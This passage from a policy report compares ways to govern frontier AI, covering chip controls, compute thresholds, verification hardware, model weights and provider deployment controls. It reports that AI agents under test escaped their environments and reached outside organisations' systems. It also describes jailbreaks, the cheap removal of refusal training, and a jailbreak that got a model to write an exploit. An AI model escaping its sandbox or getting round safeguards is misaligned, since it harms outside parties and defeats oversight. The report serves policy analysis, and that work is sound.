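The United States took the entry back to the other members, and in December 2017 they exempted the sharing of information to report flaws or respond to attacks. In The Hill, Katie Moussouris, a specialist in reporting flaws who took part in the talks, welcomed the change as substantial. The Commerce Department called the changes limited, according to WorldECR's *Cyber surveillance* (2018). The United States put the entry into its own rules only in 2022, with a broad exception for ordinary security work.

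The entry has had mixed results against spyware. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher companies with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence, after the business had closed. But a licence can only stop sales that the exporter's own government wants to stop, and the Israeli government licensed the export of Pegasus, the best-known spyware of recent years. Israel is not a member.

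### How well the responses have worked

Instruments designed for physical goods work less well for data that is easy to copy. Limits on production worked for CFCs but would not work for genetic sequences, because copying a sequence costs nothing and needs no factory. Customs officers cannot inspect a file, so the government depends on the sender to apply for a licence and usually learns of a breach only through an investigation. Contracts with a source country are hard to enforce if nobody can show where a sequence came from.

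Licensing has worked best against firms that sell openly to known customers. A spyware company cannot easily deal anonymously, because it has an office and a bank account, and its customers need updates and training. Criminals who pass the same code to one another do not apply for licences. The licences also burdened researchers, because they are identifiable and try to obey the law. The members took four years to exempt work that they had never meant to control.

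Charging companies requires no tracing, and a law could make the charge compulsory. A charge suits disputes over money, because a late payment still has value. It would do little against a dangerous use of the data, because the user would pay only afterwards, if at all.

Requiring users to register before they get data could prevent some violations. Many scientists already identify themselves and accept terms to use GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, though those terms do not oblige anyone to supply vaccines. Registration also protects only data that nobody has published elsewhere, and the negotiators on pathogens cannot assume that every laboratory will keep its sequences out of open databases.

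The public-domain exclusion has lasted because it requires little of governments. But it also lets one person put something beyond effective control everywhere by publishing it, lawfully or not. This matters more for a file that works as soon as someone runs it, such as an exploit or, given enough hardware, the weights of an AI model, than for the design of a laser, which is of little use without a factory.

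## Chips and computing power in frontier AI

An AI model is a file, and people can copy it as easily as a genetic sequence. But training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, running for months in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. Many proposals for governing frontier AI therefore start with the chips, because governments can count them, inspect the buildings that hold them and stop firms from selling them.

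### How developers make and run a model

A language model begins as billions of random numbers, called weights. During training, chips run text through the model, compare its prediction of each next word with the real one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of words. Developers then adjust the weights further, using examples of good answers (fine-tuning) and rewards for completing tasks (reinforcement learning). Inference means running the finished model to answer users.

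The computation behind frontier AI consists mainly of multiplications and additions. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. Engineers rate chips by how many FLOP they can perform per second.

A model's final training run uses only part of its developer's compute. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, which includes training. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rule that applied only to final training runs would therefore not cover most of the company's compute use.

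### Who makes the chips, and who has them

The AI chip industry is more concentrated than the CFC industry was when the ozone talks began. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the chips, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory inside the chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon.

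Some of these stages would suit a control better than others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four American designers used only about 11 per cent of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment, so a cap on wafers would mainly affect products unrelated to frontier AI. But firms make high-bandwidth memory, and the packaging that joins it to the processor, almost exclusively for AI. The same four designers bought nearly all of that memory in late 2025, so a limit on it would affect few other buyers.

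Epoch AI adds up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that firms had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that roughly 16 million were running, or 12 million if installation takes longer than assumed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar total of 17.1 million. The stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, so the current total is probably much higher.

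Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A regulator could get most records of how customers use chips from these five companies.

### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which certain duties apply to a model's developer. Regulators can estimate a planned run's compute before training starts, but they can test a model for dangerous abilities only after some training. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for, but accept that compute is only an indirect measure of risk.

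| Place | Training compute (FLOP) | Other conditions | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10^25 | None | Yes |
| California | More than 10^26 | Heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Since 1 January 2026 |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 | Model must meet other criteria too | Since 22 January 2026 |
| New York | More than 10^26 | Compute must cost over $100 million; heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | From 1 January 2027 |
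| Illinois | More than 10^26 | Heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | From 1 January 2027 |

These laws require developers to do things such as assess risks and report serious incidents, but none of them caps compute. In the EU, crossing the threshold only creates a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities", and the Commission can also designate other models, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. California counts the compute that developers use for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The Korean law covers a model only if it also meets criteria such as using state-of-the-art technology, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

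The EU relies on developers to report their own compute, as did a 2023 US executive order that the government revoked in January 2025. Illinois will go further by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with its law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

### What a run of 10^26 FLOP requires

Suppose a developer wants to reach the 10^26 threshold in 90 days, using chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second. An H100 is about that fast with 16-bit numbers and twice as fast with less precise 8-bit ones. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40 per cent of their top speed.

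10^26 FLOP ÷ (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.29 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second from each chip

1.29 × 10^19 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ≈ 32,000 chips

The 32,000 H100s would cost about 1.1 billion dollars at their 2022 price of 34,000 dollars each, though a developer could rent them instead. Few organisations can spend that much, which helps a regulator. But 32,000 is only 0.2 per cent of the 16 million running at the end of 2025. Those 16 million were enough for about 500 such runs at once, and OpenAI's roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents were enough for more than 50. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve the number of H100s needed. A run that reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations needs only 3,200 H100s for 90 days, or 32,000 for nine days.

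An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so 32,000 of them draw 32 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a whole data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, which gives 64 megawatts. OpenAI's disclosures suggest a lower figure of 35 megawatts, since it had 1.9 gigawatts for its 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. Newer chips do more work per watt, which probably explains much of the difference. The site would use as much power as 28,000 to 50,000 American homes.

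A site of that size is hard to hide, but many data centres use this much power without training a frontier model. The cluster would also have fallen below the 2023 US order's reporting threshold for computing clusters, because its top speed is 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, about a third of the 10^20 threshold. An official who wants to know about such a run has to learn both where the chips are and what they are doing.

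### Registries, declarations, inspections and attestation

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global "pause button" that would block training runs above an agreed limit. It would combine a registry of chips, identity checks on buyers, limits on chip production, and chips that stop working when they reach a FLOP cap. They say many of these parts are not ready.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) rates twenty such mechanisms by how close they are to use. Those rated "near term" need engineering but no basic research, while those rated "needs research" are plausible but have no working prototype. The table gives the ratings for the main mechanisms.

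| Instrument | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs | Give the developer's own figure for compute | Usable now |
| Cloud billing records | Show how many chips a customer used, and for how long | Usable now |
| Site inspections | Check the chips and records at a data centre | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Find large clusters | Usable now, but cannot identify AI training alone |
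| Chip registry | Record who holds each chip | Near term |
| Location checks | Show roughly where a chip is | Near term, using software |
| Metering on the chip | Count the operations a chip performs | Needs research |
| Attestation of training | Prove facts about a run without revealing the model | Needs research |
| Joint approval | Block a run unless several governments sign | Speculative |

A chip registry resembles the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep, and it is easier to maintain in one respect. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, like sealed fuel assemblies, so inspectors can count them instead of measuring liquid in pipes. But a nuclear account shows whether a state still has the material it declared, and using plutonium in a bomb would remove it from the account. A chip can train a forbidden model without leaving its rack, so counting chips would not reveal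 the violation.

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that can be answered only with a key inside the chip, and times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. That is precise enough to show that a chip sold to Europe is now in Asia. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than a million dollars over several years. Officials would learn little beyond the chip's location.

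Shavit's proposal, which Ansari describes, would have each chip periodically record a fingerprint of the weights it is working on, so that inspectors can check what it has done. The developer would keep the full snapshots and a list of the training data. An inspector could then rerun a short stretch of training from one snapshot and see whether it produces the next. Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. If a run uses 32,000 of 16 million identical chips, a random sample of about 1,500 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But this works only if inspectors can reach every chip in the sample and the registry is complete, because sampling would miss a run on unregistered chips. Researchers have also not yet shown that the reruns are secure and efficient enough for a real frontier model.

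An H100 chip already counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's software may be able to alter them. One proposed replacement would spread 10,000 security circuits across each chip. Each circuit would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1 per cent of the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that it would take four more years before enough new chips contain it. If work began now, the system would be ready between 2032 and 2034. Current chips can also verify the software running on a single processor, but Ansari reports that they cannot yet do this across the thousands of linked processors in a frontier training run.

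The instruments that a treaty between rivals would need most are therefore the least ready. Ansari argues that designers should aim for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, like the IAEA's seals, because no chip can be made tamper-proof against a determined state. He also warns that if more countries learn to make advanced chips before the new hardware is widespread, no small group of firms will be able to build it into every chip.

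### What export controls show about tracking chips

The American effort to keep advanced chips out of China is the closest thing to a test. The United States has had broad controls on exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had nevertheless brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the AI compute in China but only about 3 per cent of the chips sold worldwide. Under the ozone treaty, a leak of 3 per cent would have done little harm. But 660,000 H100s could carry out 20 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, if one owner could bring them together. A system that tracks 97 per cent of the world's chips could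 therefore still miss a run of that size.

The estimate's highest figure is more than five times its lowest because nobody has a record of where chips go after the first sale. Ansari points out that the controls assume officials can check who is using a chip, notice when a dealer in a third country resells it, and stop a banned customer from renting the same computing power online. The controls provide none of these abilities. A registry with location checks would help with resale. Dealing with rentals would require cloud providers to identify their customers, and even then a customer could divide its work among several providers.

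Controls higher up the supply chain seem to have worked better. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. New American restrictions then closed off most of that market, according to Epoch AI. Three firms make this memory, so officials had few sellers to watch. The United States and its allies also control ASML's most advanced machines, which weigh 165 tons and are much harder to smuggle than chips.

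Denying a country chips also makes it harder to track all of them. Huawei lost access to TSMC and now has its Ascend chips, which were about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025, made through a separate supply chain. If that share grows, a registry run with TSMC's help will cover less of the world's compute. China would have to agree to include its own factories, and export controls give it a reason to refuse.

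### Ordinary uses and an imperfect measure

AI chips have far more ordinary uses than highly enriched uranium. Epoch AI estimates that five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI) together accounted for about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than 40 per cent of those running. Google rents out about half of its AI compute or uses it to serve business customers. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements it shows users. A cap on chips like the one on CFCs would restrict these uses as well as frontier training. Regulators could instead check how people use the chips, but Vaynman and Volpe place high-performance computers among the technologies for which both detection and disclosure are serious problems.

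Compute is also an unreliable measure of what a model can do, and a fixed threshold goes out of date. According to Ansari, the compute used in the largest training runs has been doubling about every six months, which means it grows tenfold in 20 months. At that rate, a threshold that once covered only a handful of leading models soon covers many ordinary ones. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a new model below the threshold may be as capable as an older one above it. The EU lets the Commission update its threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold whenever a model matches an earlier leader with less compute.

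Developers can also make models more capable in ways that a count of the computing used in one training run leaves out. They can refine a finished model, reuse what a larger model has learned, or let a model do more computing each time it answers a question. All three are normal engineering practice, so developers may use them without trying to evade a rule. California's rule covers the first by counting later training. Large data centres may also become less necessary. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections, though frontier models are much larger.

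### Daley's argument that better monitoring can narrow agreement

Some of these gaps might close as monitoring improves. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) doubts that better monitoring would necessarily make a treaty easier to reach. He starts from the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections gave each side a chance to spy. The two governments left underground tests out of the treaty they signed that year.

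Daley imagines a deal in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set amount of compute and ban undeclared ones. Both could keep building more powerful models without surprising each other. To check a declaration, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same data could also show how quickly a country can assemble computing power, which sites do military work and how a leading company organises its training.

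Better analysis of such data finds more cheating but also more secrets. A series of reports that reveals little in 2026 might reveal a great deal to a more capable AI system years later. Daley expects the inspected state to respond by sharing less. The other side then becomes less certain that the inspected state is complying, and politicians who dislike the deal use the doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks increase the fear of spying, so the inspected state shares even less.

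Coe and Vaynman's condition for a deal is that enough access to deter cheating must still be safe to give, and it helps show when Daley would be right. Suppose the watching state needs 30 units of data and the inspected state can safely give 50. If better analysis cut the amount needed to 20 but the safe amount to 15, no deal would be possible. If the safe amount fell only to 45, agreement would be easier than before. The outcome depends on whether analysis improves faster at detecting violations or at extracting secrets, and Daley offers no measurements of either.

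The sensor that helped the superpowers accept missile inspections in 1987 supports a more hopeful view, because it answered only one narrow question, as location checks and attestation would. Daley accepts that this is the right aim and calls it filterability, meaning that the inspected state can confirm what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He notes that researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole treaty against a hostile government.

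Ansari's standard of visible tampering offers another partial answer, because a treaty that accepts some uncertainty from the start needs less intrusive checks. Daley would probably reply that the acceptable amount of uncertainty is a political choice. In the debate over a complete test ban, opponents stressed that a state could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity, supporters stressed how hard that would be, and the measurements did not settle how much risk was tolerable.

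Daley suggests that the two sides test monitoring methods together before their governments take firm positions. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted many of the group's ideas, so better monitoring eventually helped bring underground tests into an agreement. But that work took two decades. Daley also says that no monitoring will help if one country expects a lasting advantage from getting ahead, because it would gain nothing by warning its rival.

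Checks on a training run also have to be quick. The 32,000-chip run lasts 90 days, so a yearly audit could find it months after it finished. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery is still informative but comes too late to serve as a warning. He therefore wants checks during training and a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious site.

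## Model weights, algorithms and deployment

Training produces a file of weights, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Inspectors who count chips in a data centre don't learn where the weights go, which algorithms were used to train the model, or how it is deployed. The same four questions apply to weights, algorithms and deployment: what a rule would control, at what stage, how many actors it would have to reach, and what it would miss.

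### A model as a file

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. Real models are of similar size. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights according to Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI, or 2.8 terabytes at one byte each.

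An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the one-terabyte model and answer questions from a small group of users. A training run of 10^26 FLOP took 32,000 H100s for 90 days. A government that found every cluster big enough to train such a model would still miss most of the clusters that could run it.

Copying the weights leaves the original file in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing and the developer has to detect the copying itself. The file's size helps a little. Customers receive only short pieces of text, so a developer can cap the rate at which data leaves the servers that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, copying out a terabyte would take about eleven and a half days. A cap would not stop an employee from copying the weights to a disk, and the weights also have to be guarded at every cloud company that hosts the model. Still, only a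 few organisations hold the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights secret), and all of them have a commercial reason to protect the file. That reason may not be strong enough to make them pay for defences against a foreign intelligence service.

Developers can also publish the weights, which lets anyone keep a copy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Free programs let people run compressed versions on their own computers, where no provider sees what they ask. Users can also change the model, for example by undoing its training to refuse dangerous requests. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment that undid such training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

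The same experiment worked on a closed model, through a service that lets customers fine-tune it. Gomes therefore argues that restricting open weights does not address the main weakness. But the provider of a closed model can screen the training examples or close the fine-tuning service, and nobody can do that for weights that others have downloaded.

His argument about who depends on open models is stronger. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs, so most countries must either download a model or send their data abroad. He expects that if governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, users will move to places that no authority can see. His evidence is indirect, mostly chip smuggling and employees' use of banned chatbots at work.

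### How far behind the open models are

A rule that covers only closed weights can keep an ability out of general circulation until an open-weight model has it too. Several groups have measured this delay. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability, and its *Open-weight models* gives separate figures for hacking skill and for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the results of hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

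| Measured by | Ability | Period | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Recent models in 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

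The general gap widened slightly while AISI's hacking gap narrowed, so there is no clear trend. The lags are measured between public releases. Developers have a model before they release it, so the time from when an ability first exists to when anyone can download it is longer.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Kimi K3 then overtook it. According to The Decoder, British and American testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

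Models that lag behind the frontier can still do damage. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

### The American rule on weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department tried to control model weights much as it controls chips. A rule from its export office set out a new control on "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The law firm Steptoe says it would have been the first export control on model weights anywhere.

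The rule required a licence to send abroad the weights of any closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) explains that companies based in the United States or in eighteen close partner countries could send weights to most of the world without a licence if the facility storing them met set security standards. Applications from companies elsewhere would normally fail. China, Russia and some twenty other states could not receive the weights.

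The storage condition suited model weights better than a border check would, because a government can require locks, staff vetting and network limits at the few sites that hold them. The department also claimed authority over closed models that foreign companies trained on chips under American control, a category that includes nearly all advanced chips. The law firm Gibson Dunn doubted that foreign developers would know about this claim or comply with it.

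The rule did not cover published weights, just as the Wassenaar controls do not cover public-domain software. It also did not cover closed models weaker than the best published one. A single company could therefore have exempted every weaker closed model, including those of other companies, by publishing the weights of a model stronger than any already published.

Some of the strongest models would also have fallen below the compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, its flagship of August 2025, with 6.6 × 10^25 operations, about two thirds of the threshold. It labels the estimate speculative because OpenAI has not published the figure.

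Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the new administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites the burden on companies and the offence to dozens of countries placed in the second tier. Both objections mainly concerned the rule's chip quotas. The department did not argue that licensing weights was unworkable, and since the control never operated, nobody knows whether it would have worked.

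### What better algorithms do to a fixed threshold

Algorithmic progress lets a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. One common method, mixture of experts, divides the model into parts and uses only some of them for each word. Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion weights, of which 22 billion are active at a time, so each word takes roughly a tenth of the operations it would if all the weights were active.

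Estimates of the combined gain from such methods range from about threefold to about sixfold a year. If the gain is r per year, the compute needed for a given ability after t years is the original amount divided by r^t. The table starts from 10^26 FLOP and uses the same H100s running for 90 days.

| Time passed | Gain of 3× a year | H100s needed | Gain of 6× a year | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
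| None | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,300 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |

After two years, training a model of the same ability takes a ninth of the compute at the lower rate and a thirty-sixth at the higher rate. At 2022 prices, the chips would cost about $120 million or $30 million respectively, instead of $1.1 billion. The compute needed would fall below the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 operations after about 25 months at the lower rate, or 15 months at the higher rate.

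Estimates of how fast the required compute falls are higher still for developers who are catching up. They can read about a method the leader had to discover, hire someone who used it or learn from the leader's model. If the requirement fell tenfold each year, a follower two years behind would need a hundredth of the compute the leader used.

In Epoch AI's data, some models score about as well as others trained with far more compute. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 142.2 on the general index with an estimated 4.0 × 10^24 operations. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 142.0 three months earlier with 3.3 × 10^25, about eight times as many. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. Such pairs are a poor way to measure a yearly rate, because developers may differ in skill at any given time, the scores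 have wide margins of error, and outsiders have to guess most of the compute figures. But in both pairs, only the model trained with more compute was above the European threshold.

A single threshold therefore cannot both cover only the leading models and keep covering a particular dangerous ability. The largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, so a threshold for the first purpose has to rise at that rate. A threshold for the second has to fall three- to sixfold a year. If both started at 10^26, after two years the first would be 1.6 × 10^27 and the second between 2.8 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25, which is 144 to 576 times lower. Lowering the threshold also brings in more and more developers, which loses the main advantage of regulating large training runs.

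Controlling the methods directly looks even less promising. They spread through papers, shared code and people who change jobs, and different teams often find the same one independently. Governments have generally exempted basic research from export controls, as the Wassenaar members do. The only physical input that governments could restrict is the compute needed for experiments to discover new methods. Such experiments used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Restricting chips might therefore slow algorithmic progress, though developers who are short of chips also have the strongest reason to look for methods that need less compute.

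### Ability without a bigger training run

A developer can also spend more compute on each answer. Daley points out that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can gain new abilities this way without another training run. Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a program in 5 per cent of its attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

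1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

Running a model many times and keeping the best attempt works when success is easy to check, as with an attack that either breaks into a program or fails, and less well for an essay. A threshold on training compute misses the gain because the weights don't change. The gain depends on how much the user spends on running the model, so a rule would have to apply to whoever runs it.

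Another route is distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The original developer may have used 10^26 operations to train its model, but none of them count towards the copier's total. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of using distillation to extract its models' abilities. Requiring a licence to export weights would not prevent this, because distillation does not transfer any weights.

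A provider can limit distillation by watching for accounts that send questions in bulk and by refusing to answer some questions. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind American models at hacking. If the models it learned from refused hacking requests, their answers would have contained little about hacking to learn from. Nobody has shown that this explains the gap.

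### Public access, internal use and agents

Deployment covers at least three situations. Customers may use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface that lets their own software send it requests. The developer's staff may use it internally, often months before customers do. In either setting, the model may run as an agent, using tools to act on its own over many steps, for example by running code, browsing the web or logging in to other systems.

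Providers have the most control over customers' access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company controls access to Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. Smaller AI models called classifiers check requests and answers in real time. If a classifier finds something that looks like hacking, it blocks the request, and a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still reach nothing dangerous. As a result, the classifiers also blocked requests from programmers doing ordinary work. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse.

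Some attackers still get past a model's safeguards with prompts called jailbreaks, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to them. But when somebody finds a jailbreak, the company can train a new classifier, close the attacker's account or take the whole model offline.

A provider also has an incomplete view of how its model is used. When another company builds the model into its own product, the provider sees the requests but may not know who is making them. During internal use, the developer is both the user and the only monitor. Once the weights are public, the provider can no longer apply any of the controls it had over customers.

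### Agents that reached outside systems during tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. The UN's scientific panel on AI called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government portal for health statistics, though a review found that it had not accessed sensitive personal data. Anthropic reported that systems it was testing had also reached other organisations' computers after a configuration error gave them internet access.

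Biometric Update points out that all of this happened before the systems reached customers. A rule that applied only at release would have covered none of it. The affected organisations were not customers, so a contract or a safeguard on customers' requests could not have protected them.

The incidents also complicate the usual proposal that developers test models for dangerous abilities before release. Testing whether an agent can hack means letting it try, so more tests create more chances of an escape unless the rule also sets conditions for the test environment, such as what the agent can connect to and which passwords it holds. Biometric Update describes a related proposal by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University to rate the risk of a model in the form the developer plans to deploy, including its tools and safeguards, and to repeat the rating after updates or failures.

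Few developers run such tests, so a rule on test environments would only need to cover a few actors. But a regulator would learn of most breaches only from the developer or the victim.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public and had the safeguards described above. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and a small group of partners used it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order also applied to the company's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it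 switched both models off for everyone.

The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a company that publishes the weights of many of its models. This is Anthropic's account, and the company has an interest in the matter. The government's letter gave no details of its concern. If the account is right, the order took a model away from hundreds of millions of users while other models could still do the same thing.

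Nationality was also a poor match for the stated danger, because a jailbreak works for Americans as well as foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that one of the two legal grounds concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet the licence requirement covered foreign persons worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, warned that companies might have to check internal tools and autonomous agents that automatically pass requests to a controlled model, although an agent has no nationality and may handle data from people of several nationalities.

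The department also had to stretch the idea of an export. Its published opinions had long treated remote use of cloud software as outside the controls, because the user receives no software, and someone who sends Fable 5 a question never receives its weights. The Harvard Law Review essay described the legal basis as uncertain. Export control covers transfers, so it might suit the weights, which can leave the country as a file, but it was a poor match for a hosted model.

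Restoring access worked better where the government knew the users, just as spyware licensing worked best with identifiable customers. On 26 June the government let certain trusted American organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again, and exempted their foreign staff and Anthropic's from the controls. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, once Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Access returned the next day.

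### Providers as a control point

The suspension is also the best evidence for a more optimistic view. Few companies run frontier models, and each can see its customers' requests, change its safeguards centrally and withdraw a model. Anthropic withdrew one worldwide on the evening it received the binding order. No party to the ozone treaty could have done that with the CFCs already inside refrigerators. Within two weeks, on the day the government relaxed the order, another developer followed an informal government request and released new frontier models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

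A rule for providers would govern how models are used, so it could cover much of what a compute threshold misses. This includes models trained with less compute through better algorithms and models that become more capable when run for longer on each problem. Providers can also detect some distillation. To be effective, the rule would have to cover internal use and testing, because the 2026 escapes came from the providers themselves. A company may withdraw a product to protect the public, but it has less reason to report its own failure, so someone else would need access to its logs.

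According to Biometric Update, however, each provider sets its own criteria for vetting users and cutting them off. A user turned away by one can try another, including providers in countries that have not agreed to the rule. Only closed models have few providers, since anyone with enough chips can offer a model whose weights are published. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of models for hacking risk does not so far cover open ones.

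For hacking skills, the 2026 measurements suggest that control through providers lasts four to seven months after a closed model's release. This delay is useful if the people who maintain important software get the strongest model first and fix the flaws it finds, as the Mythos 5 partners were meant to do. Defenders also have to install the fixes, and the Firefox attacks exploited the days between publishing a fix and delivering it. The delay is much less useful against a danger that nobody can patch.

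## Matching frontier AI to the instruments of existing regimes

States could add AI to what an existing regime covers, or they could copy the regime's instrument into a new agreement. Adding AI would usually mean rewriting a treaty whose text covers plutonium, poisons, ozone-depleting gases or aircraft. Of the candidate regimes, only the Wassenaar Arrangement already lists software. Copying an instrument avoids the rewriting, but the instrument would still have to control chips, weights, algorithms or deployment.

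The table assumes that states have agreed to apply each instrument to AI. "In law only" means that the rule would cover the item but inspectors would have no good way to check it.

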